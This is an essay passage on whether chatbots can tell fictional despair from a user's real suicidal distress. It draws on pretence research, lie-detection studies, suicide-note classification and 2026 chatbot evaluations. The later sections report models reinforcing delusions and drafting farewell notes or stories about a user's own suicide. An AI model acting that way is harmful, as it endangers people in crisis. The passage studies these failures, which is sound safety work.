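The chatbot can avoid most of this by waiting for a break between scenes and asking only when something suggests that the user, not just the character, may be in distress. It can also avoid asking again without a new reason. If the user is writing a novel and has said nothing worrying about themselves, the banner alone is probably enough.

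Current models differ widely in how often they ask about a user's safety. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, using a fixed script for the user's messages. In each conversation, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down help and eventually changed the subject to medieval history. During the history discussion, GPT-5.6 Luna asked about the user's safety in 90.7% of its replies and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 0.7%.

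The first figure is easier to defend than it sounds, because the user had clearly disclosed suicidal thoughts a few messages earlier. But if a model responded this way to one ambiguous line from a fictional sailor, users couldn't finish a story with it.

### Users who tell the chatbot not to refer them to help

Some writers start a role-play by telling the chatbot to stay in character and never mention helplines. This is a reasonable request about style, and a chatbot can follow it while only the character is in despair. But the request gives the chatbot much less reason to stay silent if the user later says, as themselves, that they want to die. Telling Claude to leave out helplines presumably wouldn't remove Anthropic's banner, since a separate system produces it. SB 243 has no exception for users who prefer not to see a notice.

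Other users refuse help after disclosing distress. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. The simulated user then refused, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", until the chatbot stopped recommending it or had been refused ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five model lines tested in two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

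A chatbot can stop urging outside help and still check on the user. Claude Opus 5.5 urged outside help in only 2.6% of its replies to refusals, but it asked about the user's safety in all of them. It also mentioned outside help again after the change of subject in 76% of its conversations. Gemini 3.7 Flash urged outside help in nearly every reply to a refusal but asked about safety in only 2% of them. Asking how someone is doing is probably better than repeating the same phone number ten times after they have said no, though Nepal and colleagues stress that nobody has tested which approach leads more people to seek help. They also found that chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could leave an isolated person relying on software. They ran the tests without system prompts, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

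Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged users to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. Among the Dutch participants, the most common reason for not contacting the helpline was that their problems did not seem serious enough. A chatbot could respond in one sentence that many helplines take calls from people who are not in crisis. The trial gives little reason to expect this to prompt an immediate call, because the tailored messages, which addressed such reasons, drew no more clicks than the standard advice. It might still make a later call more likely, and it would at least respond to what the user had said.

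## Can people tell pretending from real feeling?

Treating an adult's fiction as fiction makes sense only if the fictional framing is a reliable sign of what the person means. It usually is when people can see each other. Toddlers join in pretend games before they can speak in full sentences, and theatregoers know that an actor's death on stage is pretend. But they have cues besides words, and the person pretending normally wants them to understand. How far a chatbot can rely on the framing depends on how many of those cues remain in a typed conversation and whether the user wants to be understood.

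### "This is play"

In January 1952 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson visited a zoo in San Francisco to look for evidence that animals know their signals are only signals. He saw two young monkeys playing. Their movements were similar to those of a fight but not quite the same, and he could see that neither monkey took it for one. In a 1955 essay, reprinted in his *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), Bateson argued that animals can play like this only if they also exchange a message meaning "this is play". A playful nip then stands for a bite but does not mean what a bite would.

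Bateson thought that such a message frames everything the players do while the game lasts. He compared it to a picture frame, which shows viewers that they should not look at the picture the way they look at the wallpaper. He also counted punctuation marks as small signals of this sort, so writers can set a frame too. For example, if the user playing the shipwrecked sailor puts the line in quotation marks, that suggests a character is speaking.

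People can also fake such signals. Bateson contrasted body odour, which an animal can't help giving off, with perfume, which a person chooses to wear. Once people control a signal, they can use it to mislead, so others have reason to distrust it. Users control nearly everything in a typed message, including "haha" and "it's for my novel".

A frame can also fail when nobody intends to deceive. Bateson's example was a peace-making ceremony in the Andaman Islands in which each side lets the other strike it. If somebody mistakes a ceremonial blow for a real one, the ceremony turns into a battle. He also described games built around the question "Is this play?", such as the hazing of new members of a group. A chatbot user could do something similar by typing a bleak line in a joking conversation and deciding whether it was a joke only after seeing how the chatbot reacts.

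### How a child keeps a banana from becoming a telephone

The psychologist Alan Leslie asked why pretending doesn't confuse small children. A toddler who sees her mother talking into a banana could learn something false about bananas, or about her mother. If she counted bananas as telephones, her idea of a telephone would soon be useless. Yet children begin to pretend at about 18 to 24 months, when they are still learning what ordinary objects are for.

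Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, proposed that the mind keeps pretence in a kind of quarantine. With a toy tea set, it would work like this:

1. The child sees that a cup is empty.
2. Her mind copies this thought and puts the copy in something like quotation marks, which suspend its normal connection with the truth. Leslie called this decoupling.
3. She changes the copy to "this empty cup contains tea". The original thought stays as it was, so she still knows that the cup is empty.
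4. She attaches the copy to whoever is pretending, either herself or somebody else.

The child can still reason about the pretend tea. If she tips the cup over, the tea spills and the table gets wet in the game. But by Leslie's rule, whatever follows from a pretend thought is also pretend, so she won't believe that the real table is wet.

A chatbot that followed the same rule would record "the sailor doesn't want to be here tomorrow" as something the user is pretending, and conclude nothing about the user from that alone. A safety summary that attributed a character's wish to die to the user would break the rule.

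Psychologists still disagree about the details. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued that the mind keeps pretend thoughts in a separate workspace, which a child can use without thinking about anyone's mental state. Andrási and Király (2023) review the debate in *The Red Spots Are Now Lava, We Shouldn’t Step on Them* and think recent evidence favours Leslie. On either account, the pretence stays separate from what the child believes.

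Neither theory gives an observer a sure way to recognise pretence. Leslie pointed out that the same behaviour can come from different states of mind. A toddler who pushes a toy car and makes engine noises may be pretending it is a real car, or may just have learned that this is what people do with toy cars. Even a knowing smile or an exaggerated gesture doesn't prove that the toddler is pretending. Searle had made the same point about novels, whose wording alone doesn't show that they are fiction.

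### What pretenders do to be understood

People who pretend usually make it obvious. In a 2004 study, Angeline Lillard and David Witherington compared mothers who pretended to eat in front of their toddlers with mothers who really ate. When they pretended, the mothers moved faster, made sound effects, smiled in an exaggerated way and varied the pitch of their voices more. They also tended to catch the child's eye, pretend and then smile, as if to check that the child had understood. Japanese mothers also smiled more often, looked at their toddlers for longer and used more sound effects when they pretended.

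Parents give different explicit cues when they are joking than when they are pretending, and toddlers use these cues to decide how to behave, according to *Parents Produce Explicit Cues which Help Toddlers Distinguish Joking and Pretending* (Hoicka and Butcher, 2015). By age three, children can also distinguish pretending to do something from trying to do it. When Rakoczy, Tomasello and Striano (2004) showed them an adult performing similar actions either playfully or with signs of effort, the children responded differently.

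The cues people use to recognize pretending seem to change with age. In Ma and Lillard's *What Makes an Act a Pretense One* (2013), five-year-olds relied on whether the content of an action was odd, while adults could use the person's movements when the content was hidden.

Good actors remove these signals on purpose. In *Is It Oscar-Worthy?*, Goldstein and Bloom (2015) showed eight pairs of short videos to 46 children aged three to five and to ten adults. In each pair, one actor performed the same script twice, such as dropping a glass and being sad about it. One version was realistic. In the other, the actor overdid the emotion, looked into the camera and smiled even when the script was sad. Adults strongly preferred the realistic acting. The three- and five-year-olds had no clear preference, and the four-year-olds preferred the overacted version.

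Goldstein and Bloom argue that nobody could tell good realistic acting from real life by the behaviour alone. Adults know the difference because they can see a stage or screen, or recognise conventions such as background music and camera angles. Without these cues they can make mistakes, as some listeners did when they took the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds* for news.

The same reasoning applies to novelists. Someone who writes despair well leaves out the exaggeration that would mark it as pretend, so better writing contains fewer signs that it is fiction. Clumsy melodrama would be easier for a chatbot to classify, but a user who is safe won't necessarily write badly.

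### Children's judgments of sadness and anger

In *Identifying Emotional Expressions* (2020), Serrat, Amadó and colleagues tested how well children recognise emotions that other children are only pretending to have. They recruited 91 pupils from four schools in Spain and excluded those who couldn't pick out an angry face and a sad face from a set of drawings, which left 79 children aged three to eight. To make sure the children understood the question, the experimenter drank some water, then pretended to drink from an empty glass, and explained which was which.

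The children then watched silent videos of about a minute each. In the videos of pretend sadness, one child played a mother who got angry with her baby, and the child playing the baby pretended to be sad. In the videos of pretend anger, two children pretended that a doll was throwing food or had knocked down a tower, and one of them pretended to be angry with it. Each video ended with a still image of the emotional expression. The experimenter asked each viewer whether the child in the video was really sad or angry or only pretending, and why they thought so.

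There were two videos of each pretend emotion, so a viewer who guessed would get one right on average.

| Age of the viewers | Pretend sadness, correct out of 2 | Pretend anger, correct out of 2 | Total out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 (36 children) | 1.61 | 0.89 | 2.50 |
| 6 to 8 (43 children) | 2.00 | 1.84 | 3.84 |

The younger children did well on sadness but no better than chance on anger. Children reached the maximum score for sadness at five and came close to it for anger at six. Serrat and colleagues suggest that pretend sadness may be easier to see in a face, but they can't rule out that the difference came from the particular videos.

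The reasons children gave were related to how often they were right.

| Reason for the answer | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| The children in the video were playing | 98% |
| The child's expression or emotion | 89% |
| No reason, or one that made no sense | 70% |
| What had happened in the scene, or how the child behaved | 63% |

One successful explanation was that the girl, not the doll, had knocked down the tower. A less useful one was that she was angry because the doll had knocked it down, which is true within the game but doesn't show whether the anger is real. Older children mentioned play and emotional expressions more often, while younger ones relied more on the events of the story.

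For anger, children explained 82% of their correct answers by the context, meaning either the play or the events, and only 11% by the facial expression. For sadness, the shares were almost equal, at 42% and 43%. So children often explained a correct judgment by the context even when they could see a face.

The 98% figure probably overstates how much it helps to notice that people are playing. Viewers who thought the anger was real would be unlikely to explain it by saying the children were playing, so giving play as a reason partly repeats the answer that the anger was pretend.

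A more serious limitation is that Serrat and colleagues also showed four videos of real emotions but didn't analyse the answers in this study. A child who called every emotion pretend would have got a perfect score. The results therefore show how often children recognise pretence, but not how often they mistake real sadness for a game, which is the mistake that would make a chatbot miss a disclosure of real distress.

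### Crying inside and outside a game

Serrat and colleagues describe earlier experiments that give more direct evidence about the setting. In a 2011 study, Ai Mizokawa told picture stories about crying children to four- and five-year-olds, who were better at distinguishing pretend crying from real crying when the story involved pretend play. In a 2013 study by Francesc Sidera and colleagues, most four-year-olds understood that someone who looks sad during a pretend game is not really sad.

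Judging faces without a scene seems much harder. Amy Dawel and colleagues found in 2015 that children aged 8 to 12 had particular trouble telling genuine sadness from fake, though adults did better. These children were older than the preschoolers who recognised pretend sadness in the Spanish videos. The tasks differed too much to compare directly, but the results suggest that the younger children succeeded largely because they could see a game.

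Children use this kind of evidence very early. In another experiment, 19-month-olds could tell that an adult's show of pain wasn't real when a hammer had missed the adult's hand. When a user writes that they have just had the worst day of their life, a chatbot can't see what happened that day.

Relying on the setting can also lead to mistakes. If children assume that anyone who looks sad during a game is pretending, they may misjudge a child who has started to cry for real. A chatbot that made the same assumption would dismiss anything a user said during a story.

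### Play fights and real fights

Teachers have to judge whether children are playing or really fighting at almost every break time. In a play fight, children usually laugh or smile, hold back their blows, take turns being on top and stay together afterwards. In a real fight, they are more likely to frown or cry, hit hard and separate when it is over. Most of these differences are easy to see, but whether the children stay together only becomes clear at the end.

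Adults and children tend to agree on whether a filmed fight is playful or real. Boulton (1993), in *A Comparison of Adults’ and Children's Abilities*, showed 44 adults a video of playful and aggressive fights that 8- and 11-year-olds had already judged. The adults' majority view matched the children's. Schäfer and Smith (1996), in *Teachers’ perceptions of play fighting and real fighting in primary school*, found that 30 teachers tended to agree with 20 children aged five to seven about 20 filmed fights. The teachers mentioned a wider range of cues than the children.

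Yet the same teachers said they had difficulty telling the two apart at school about a third of the time. Sometimes they had missed part of a complicated sequence, and sometimes children had given them false information. These explanations suggest that the teachers' difficulty often came from missing evidence, not only from misinterpreting it. A chatbot has an advantage over them within a single conversation because it receives everything the user has typed. But it can't observe what happened earlier in the user's day, and the user may also give it false information.

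The teachers also believed that nearly a third of play fights turn into real ones. In observations of 44 boys aged six to eight in Sheffield, about 1% of play fights did, according to Tes' *When is a fight not a fight?* At that rate, a teacher would have to break up about 100 play fights to prevent one real fight, rather than the roughly three implied by the teachers' estimate.

Peter Smith, who worked on the research, thought that teachers might overestimate the danger of play fighting because they concentrate on troublemakers. Tes' *Boys will be boys* reports that play fights turned nasty only when someone got hurt by accident or a troublemaker provoked the other child. People who work on chatbot safety could make the same mistake, since they spend much of their time on cases that went wrong and see few of the dark stories that ended harmlessly. But the 1% figure can't be used to estimate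 how often role-play hides distress, because the group of boys was small and a friendly fight that gets out of hand is different from a game that somebody started while already in trouble.

Tes also describes the teachers' estimate differently from Schäfer and Smith. In the newspaper's version, about 30% of serious fights grew out of play, which is different from the share of play fights that turn serious. The distinction matters for chatbots too, because many people in distress might turn to role-play even if only a tiny share of role-plays involved someone in distress.

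### Agreeing on the game together

A preschooler in Andrási and Király's laboratory announced that the red spots on a rug were now lava and that nobody should step on them. The rule existed only because the players accepted it, and it applied only to that game on that rug. Two-year-olds can already keep track of what an object stands for when it changes from one game to the next, and they expect their partners to follow the current rule. Preschoolers also notice who knows the rule, so they have no reason to expect a newcomer to avoid the lava.

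Adults do this in a more organised way. Kapitany, Hampejs and Goldstein (2022), in *Pretensive Shared Reality*, use the example of Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which a few people describe what their characters do. A rule book sets out what the characters can do, and a game master tells the story and referees. Players know what their characters are thinking, but the characters must behave as if they know nothing about the players. This separation keeps the game coherent, although a player may feel real grief when a character dies.

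In a role-play with a chatbot, the chatbot is often the storyteller, the referee and every other character. There is usually no rule book, and no other player to notice if the user goes quiet. Users can also change the rules without saying so, for example by having their sailor character talk about the user's real job. The chatbot may continue the story, and the user could take that as agreement to the new rules.

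Kapitany and colleagues don't count writing fiction as shared play. Unlike the user playing the sailor, a novelist who asks a chatbot for a chapter hasn't agreed with it to play characters. The only evidence of pretense may be one sentence at the start of the request. In a long role-play, the chatbot at least has a record of how the user helped to build the game.

Bateson wrote that players often have to remind themselves that they are playing. Face to face, they can do this constantly without interrupting the game, with a glance or a grin after a hard push. They can also stop to talk. Bateson imagined two people who break off a game of canasta to discuss the rules, then resume with different ones. A chatbot does much the same when it steps out of a story to ask about the user's safety, because it separates talk about the game from the game itself.

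### What is left in a typed conversation

Some play signals have typed equivalents, but these are usually weaker.

| Signal in person | Nearest equivalent in a chat | Why it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| A smile or laugh | "Haha" or a smiling emoji | The user can type it while crying |
| A change in the voice | Capital letters or stretched words | A user who wants a realistic scene will avoid them |
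| Eye contact before the action and a smile after it | A remark out of character | It interrupts the story, so users make few of them |
| A toy or an empty cup | A description of the ship and the storm | The user can describe real despair in the same setting |
| Laughing together when the fight is over | A friendly message after the scene ends | The user may just close the window |

Written set-ups are the cue that transfers best to a chatbot. If a user has spent ten minutes naming the ship and choosing a crew, the chatbot has good evidence that a game is going on, much as the children in Spain could see one in the videos. This supports the second view in one respect, since a chatbot would be unreasonable to treat each line of an elaborate adventure as a possible confession. But the set-up is evidence only about the activity, and a user who is fully committed to the game may still be desperately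 unhappy.

The signals are also less reliable when someone doesn't want to be understood. The mothers wanted their toddlers to know that the food was imaginary, and the boys in Sheffield had good reason to let their friends know that a punch was not serious. Research on play signals is mostly about people who cooperate in this way. Users who want to hide their distress can add "lol" to a sincere sentence or have a character say it, and a chatbot that relies on play signals will mistake their distress for play. Whether observers can detect deliberate concealment is a question for research on lie detection.

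Missing signals are hard to interpret too. If a friend playing the captain heard the sailor say "I don't want to be here tomorrow" and saw no smile afterwards, the friend might reasonably worry. A chatbot playing the captain can never see the user smile, so it can't learn anything from the absence of a smile. It could invite the user to keep playing by having the captain joke about the ship's biscuits. A user who is enjoying the story might joke back, but so might a user who is trying to seem fine, and a flat reply could just mean that the user didn't find the joke funny.

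## Can sincerity be judged from written words alone?

Pretending and deceiving both involve acting as if something false were true, but they differ in what the other person is meant to believe. The mothers who pretended to eat wanted their toddlers to realize they were pretending, whereas a lie fails if the listener recognizes it.

A user may give their own despair to a fictional character, such as a sailor on a ship in a storm, so that nobody will ask about it. This user is deceiving the chatbot by pretending. The ship, the storm and the quotation marks all suggest that the user is only playing, which is what the user wants the chatbot to think. The user doesn't have to say anything false about themselves, because every sentence is about the sailor.

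| The user | In real distress? | What the user wants the chatbot to believe | What the user is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist writing about a despairing sailor | No | This is fiction | Pretending |
| Someone hiding their own despair in the sailor | Yes | This is only fiction | Deceiving |
| A tester acting out a crisis | No | The crisis is real | Deceiving |
| Someone asking for help | Yes | The distress is real | Disclosing sincerely |

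A novelist and a person hiding their despair both want the chatbot to conclude that they are writing fiction, and they could send it identical messages. Research on play signals offers little help in telling them apart. Research on lie detection is more relevant because it studies people who are trying to mislead.

### How often people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 messages lasting a little under a minute. The judges did not know the speakers and had no training or equipment to help them.

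Usually half of the messages were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Even the most successful group in the collection averaged 73%.

People who watched silent video judged sincerity least accurately, at about the level of chance. People who read a transcript did better, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who heard the speaker, with or without video. So a chatbot that has only text may lose little accuracy when a user is trying to mislead it, but it loses more when a user is openly playing, because it misses the play signals in their face and voice.

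Lies were slightly harder to detect in experiments that gave speakers time to prepare, and chatbot users also have that time because they can rewrite a message before sending it. Judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges who hadn't. This gives some support to the view that a chatbot should consider the whole conversation, but the gain is small.

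Bond and DePaulo left out experiments in which speakers played an imagined person in an imagined situation, as well as judgments of emotion, including emotions that people were trying to conceal. Someone who hides despair in a role-play is both playing a character and concealing an emotion, so the 54% accuracy figure doesn't estimate how often a reader would notice, though it is a reason to distrust anyone who feels sure they would.

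Adults are no better at judging whether children are telling the truth than at judging other adults. In 2017 Jennifer Gongola, Nicholas Scurich and Jodi Quas combined 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged statements by 1,858 children aged 3 to 15. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, the adults were right 54% of the time overall, slightly better than chance. They recognised 63.8% of true statements and 47.5% of lies, and the figure for lies did not differ significantly from guessing. Professionals such as teachers, social workers and police officers did only slightly better than laypeople. Adults who felt more confident were right a little more often, but the link was too weak to rely on.

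### Believing people by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains these results with truth-default theory. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, he says that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This habit is sensible, because most of what people tell each other is true and checking everything would make conversation impossible, but it lets an occasional liar succeed. It also explains why judges recognise more truths than lies, since anyone who leans towards answering "true" will be right about more of the truths than the lies.

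Levine thinks accuracy in detecting lies is slightly above chance because a few people are terrible liars. Most others lie fairly well, and how honest they seem has little to do with whether they are telling the truth.

If people recognise truths more often than lies, their overall score depends on how many lies the experimenter includes. Hee Sun Park and Levine expressed this as a formula:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

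The table applies it to Bond and DePaulo's averages of 61% and 47%, and compares the typical judge with someone who believes everybody.

| Share of messages that are lies | Typical judge, overall accuracy | Believes everybody, overall accuracy | Lies caught by the typical judge | Lies caught by believing everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 47% | None |
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 47% | None |
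| 0.5% | 61% | 99.5% | 47% | None |

The typical judge's score rises from 54% to 61% without any improvement in skill. Levine and his colleagues varied the share of lies in experiments and found the straight-line relationship the formula predicts. But in 343 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo analysed, exactly half of the messages were lies, probably far from the proportion in everyday life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind.

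The last row of the table matches the earlier example, in which 1 in 200 adults who ask for a dark story is at risk. A chatbot that treated every such request as fiction would be correct for 99.5% of users but would miss everyone at risk. A company could make this look like an excellent result by reporting only the overall accuracy. The useful figures are sensitivity and specificity, reported separately.

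Making the judge more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. In Bond and DePaulo's data, groups of judges that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths. The groups differed mostly in how suspicious they were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. A chatbot told to be warier of fiction might likewise catch more hidden distress only by doubting more people who are really writing fiction.

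### Genuine suicide notes and notes written on request

A closer test of the chatbot's problem uses notes by people who died by suicide and notes by people who were only imagining it. The psychologists Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow published the first collection of both kinds in 1957, and *Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack* describes it as the most frequently quoted collection of suicidal texts.

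*The Development and Validation of Statistical Prediction Rules* (Jones and Bennell, 2007) describes how Shneidman and Farberow obtained 33 genuine suicide notes from 1945 to 1953 with the help of the Los Angeles County coroner's office. They then asked 33 other people of similar age and occupation to write the note they might leave if they were planning to take their own life. These requested notes are a kind of fiction, since the writers adopted the voice of a person in despair and the researchers knew this.

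In *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing* (2010), Pestian, Nasrallah and colleagues asked 11 mental health professionals and 31 psychiatric trainees to sort the 66 notes into genuine and requested. The professionals included psychiatrists, psychiatric social workers and emergency doctors with mental health training. The researchers gave the same task to nine machine-learning algorithms.

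| Who sorted the notes | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Psychiatric trainees | 49% in the paper's summary, 51% in its detailed results |
| Mental health professionals | 63% |
| Best of the nine algorithms | 78% |

Doctors training in psychiatry did no better than chance at telling real suicide notes from invented ones. The professionals did better, but their score may not be very stable. In an earlier study, *Using Natural Language Processing to Classify Suicide Notes*, Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues (2008) found that five professionals got 71% right. The best algorithm again scored 78%, which was not significantly different from the professionals' score.

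### What gave the notes away

The algorithms in the 2010 comparison started with 1,063 features of the notes, and the researchers kept the 66 that best separated the two groups. Many were ordinary words, such as "love", "now" and "things". Others were parts of speech, readability scores, and emotional themes such as hopelessness and regret. Three mental health professionals had labelled the themes, so the algorithms' success depended partly on human reading.

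Some of the clearest differences had little to do with emotion. The genuine notes averaged 109 words and the requested ones 66. The genuine notes were also easier to read, at roughly a fifth-grade level rather than a seventh-grade one. People writing at a researcher's request may stop sooner, and if so, length would not help a chatbot judge the sincerity of a user who is forty pages into writing a novel.

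Jones and Bennell analysed the same notes and found that the genuine ones expressed about twice as much affection, gratitude and concern for other people as the requested ones. They also contained about twice as many practical instructions for the people left behind. The two groups were almost equally likely to explain the decision, which 26 of the 33 genuine notes and 27 of the requested ones did. The people imagining a final note seem to have underestimated how warm a real one can be. A chatbot that looks only for gloom could therefore miss a genuine note.

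Jones and Bennell's best statistical rule used only two features, positive emotion and average sentence length. When they tested the rule on each note after calculating it from the other notes only, it classified 68.2% correctly. They also report an "accuracy score" of .82, which means that the rule would rank a randomly chosen pair of one genuine and one requested note in the right order about 82% of the time, not that it classified 82% of notes correctly.

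### From 66 notes to an open conversation

The best algorithm would probably score below 78% on new notes. With 66 features and only 66 notes, an algorithm can easily learn coincidences, such as a name that happens to appear in several genuine notes. Pestian and colleagues trained each algorithm on notes drawn at random, with repeats allowed, then tested it on all 66, so on average about 63% of the test notes would also have been in the training sample. They corrected for this overlap but acknowledge that the method tends to overestimate accuracy. Picking the best of nine algorithms inflates the estimate further, because the top scorer will usually have had some luck.

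Research on lying has had a similar problem. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that small studies and journals' preference for striking results may have made particular behaviours look like much better signs of lying than they are.

Genuine cases would also be much rarer among the messages a chatbot receives than in the original collection, where half the notes were genuine. Suppose the algorithm could correctly classify 78% of genuine cases and 78% of the others, and a company ran it on 10,000 dark stories, 50 of them by people in danger. It would flag 39 of those 50 people, along with 2,189 of the 9,950 who were safe, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. In the original collection, 78% of its flags would have been correct.

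The collection's writers also differ from a chatbot's users. All were white Protestant men in the United States. The researchers screened out anyone they suspected of a personality disorder or "a tendency toward morbid thoughts", asked them to write about the happiest day of their lives instead, and discarded what they wrote. This was humane, but it removed the people whose invented notes might have been most convincing, and would presumably have removed many novelists who write about suicide.

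The people who wrote the genuine notes weren't hiding anything, so the experiment tests whether readers can tell open despair from an amateur's imitation of it. A user who disguises their despair as the sailor's is harder to judge, and so is a skilled novelist. Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017) also point out in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter* that a final note may differ from the writing of someone who has suicidal thoughts but has made no decision.

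### Serious and flippant posts

Burnap and colleagues studied how people use suicidal language on Twitter, where much of it is a joke or an exaggeration. Someone might write that they want to kill themselves because a shop has run out of their favourite crisps. The researchers asked crowdsourced annotators to sort 1,000 tweets into seven categories, including possible suicidal intent, flippant references and news reports. At least four annotators labelled each tweet.

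The researchers then dropped every tweet on which fewer than three-quarters of the annotators agreed, leaving 816. Of these, 30% were flippant and 13% suggested suicidal intent. The best classifier found 74% of the tweets that annotators considered suicidal, and 64% of its "suicidal" labels matched theirs. Of the 78 suicidal tweets, it labelled 15 as flippant, which would be missed disclosures if the annotators were right.

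These scores overstate the classifier's performance, because the researchers had removed the tweets that people found hardest to judge. When they drew another 2,000 tweets from a full year, three out of four annotators agreed on a category for only 1,121. A line like the sailor's would probably be among the other 879. The annotators reached the same level of agreement on 1,731 of another 2,000 tweets when asked a simpler question, whether the person was suicidal.

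In *Detecting suicidality on Twitter* (2015), O'Dea, Wan and colleagues had researchers code tweets in pairs, with one specialist in mental health and one in computer science. They first tried to divide tweets into "concerning" and "not concerning", but found this too crude and added a middle category for any tweet they were unsure about. They instructed coders not to assume that "lol" made a tweet flippant. Of 1,822 tweets, 14% were judged strongly concerning, 29% were judged safe to ignore, and the rest, more than half, went into the middle category.

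The coders agreed on about three-quarters of the tweets, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). All of them said the task was difficult. O'Dea and colleagues report that their classifier "correctly identified 80%" of the strongly concerning tweets, but this figure is its precision. Its recall was 53%, so it missed nearly half of the tweets the coders had rated strongly concerning.

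In *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter*, two coders judged whether tweets were about actual suicide, with a kappa of 0.44 between them. They agreed on nearly all the tweets that were about suicide and disagreed mostly over which ones were not. BERT, an early language model, had the same difficulty, and its kappa was only 0.15 with one coder and 0.21 with the other. People seem to find it easier to agree that a post is serious than that it is harmless, which may be one reason developers choose classifiers that raise too many false alarms.

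None of these studies established whether the people who posted the tweets were in distress, so a "correct" label is only one that matches strangers' judgments. Burnap and colleagues compared the daily number of apparently suicidal tweets with the daily number of suicides in England and Wales, and found almost no correlation. They think a day may be too short a period for the comparison. They also cite a Japanese survey of young Twitter users, in which having tweeted "want to commit suicide" was strongly associated with a past suicide attempt, and having tweeted "want to die" less strongly. Wording can therefore provide some information about the writer, although either phrase can also appear in fiction.

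### What better readers could and couldn't change

The classifiers in these studies were crude by current standards. The one that O'Dea and colleagues built mostly counted single words, so it could not recognize a joke. A current language model can easily distinguish a complaint about crisps from a plea for help, and most of the proprietary models that Kalinich and colleagues tested outperformed clinicians. The older classifiers' scores should not count as evidence of what current models can do.

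Disagreement among human readers is a harder problem, because a better model would have only the same words to work with, and those words may not show whether the writer was sincere. Developers also need correct labels to train and test a model, and a majority vote among unsure annotators is a poor substitute for knowing how the writer felt.

Testing a current model on the 1957 notes would be less informative than it sounds, because the model may have seen the notes and the answers during training. Shneidman and Farberow published them in a book, and researchers have discussed them for decades. Newer collections are often used for a different task. *Automatic identification of suicide notes with a transformer-based deep learning model* compares suicide notes with prisoners' last statements and with posts that have no obvious connection to suicide. A model could tell these apart by recognising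 the subject. Some of the suicide notes also came from online posts whose writers may still be alive.

In a better experiment, researchers would ask volunteers to write stories about despair, interview them separately about their own state of mind, and test whether a model could tell from the stories which volunteers were struggling. The experiment would need clinicians on hand and skilled writers among both the struggling volunteers and the others. It would still miss people who hide their distress from interviewers.

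### Evidence from outside the passage

Levine notes that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or other evidence, and very few by watching the speaker. Knowing the background to a statement also helps people judge whether it is honest, which is a reason to read a story alongside the rest of the conversation.

Questions can also help, depending on the kind. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers who hear someone being questioned become more likely to believe that person but no better at telling whether the person is lying. If the user playing the sailor answered a question with "It's just a story", a chatbot might likewise become more trusting without learning much.

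Questions designed to draw out useful information improved accuracy in Levine's experiments. A chatbot could ask why a user has stopped sleeping and answering their friends. If the user has a new baby, that would explain both, and they would probably have more to say about it.

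## Do current models catch distress inside fiction?

Current chatbots nearly always recognise distress when a user states it plainly. They do worse when the distress appears inside a request for a story, because they tend to treat the story as a task to finish. The best evidence is a large evaluation of chatbots published in August 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour.

### Fifty thousand simulated conversations

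Transluce wanted to know how chatbots respond to people with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. To avoid exposing anyone in crisis to possible harm, it used simulated users, which are language models instructed to act as people in order to test a chatbot. The evaluation had three steps:

1. Transluce created profiles for 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases.
2. The simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of models that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026.
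3. Automated judges, which were also language models, scored the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour, from encouraging suicide to connecting the user with human help.

The same profile could be used with many models, which allowed comparisons that aren't possible with real conversations, since no two real users have the same conversation.

More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory. Transluce checked its judges and simulated users using human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised data about real use. Axios' *Study* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce the patterns they found, not the conversations.

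Some of the companies being tested also supplied data for the test. Transluce has published a template of its agreements with them, along with the transcripts and the judges' scores, so outsiders can check the results.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older models did. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

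Transluce could test the older models only through the developers' interface, which bypasses the consumer app, so people who used those models in an app may have had different replies. For newer models, Transluce compared the interface with the apps and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. This makes it harder to dismiss other researchers' results, such as those of Peart and colleagues, on the grounds that they tested models outside the apps.

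### A story about the user's own death

Many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats a user's situation as a practical task. Recent models are still willing to write a story when details suggest it may be about the user's own suicide. In a few cases they also helped users prepare for death, for example by drafting farewell notes to loved ones. Transluce calls the story-writing a "gray area" and lists each model's rates in an interactive table.

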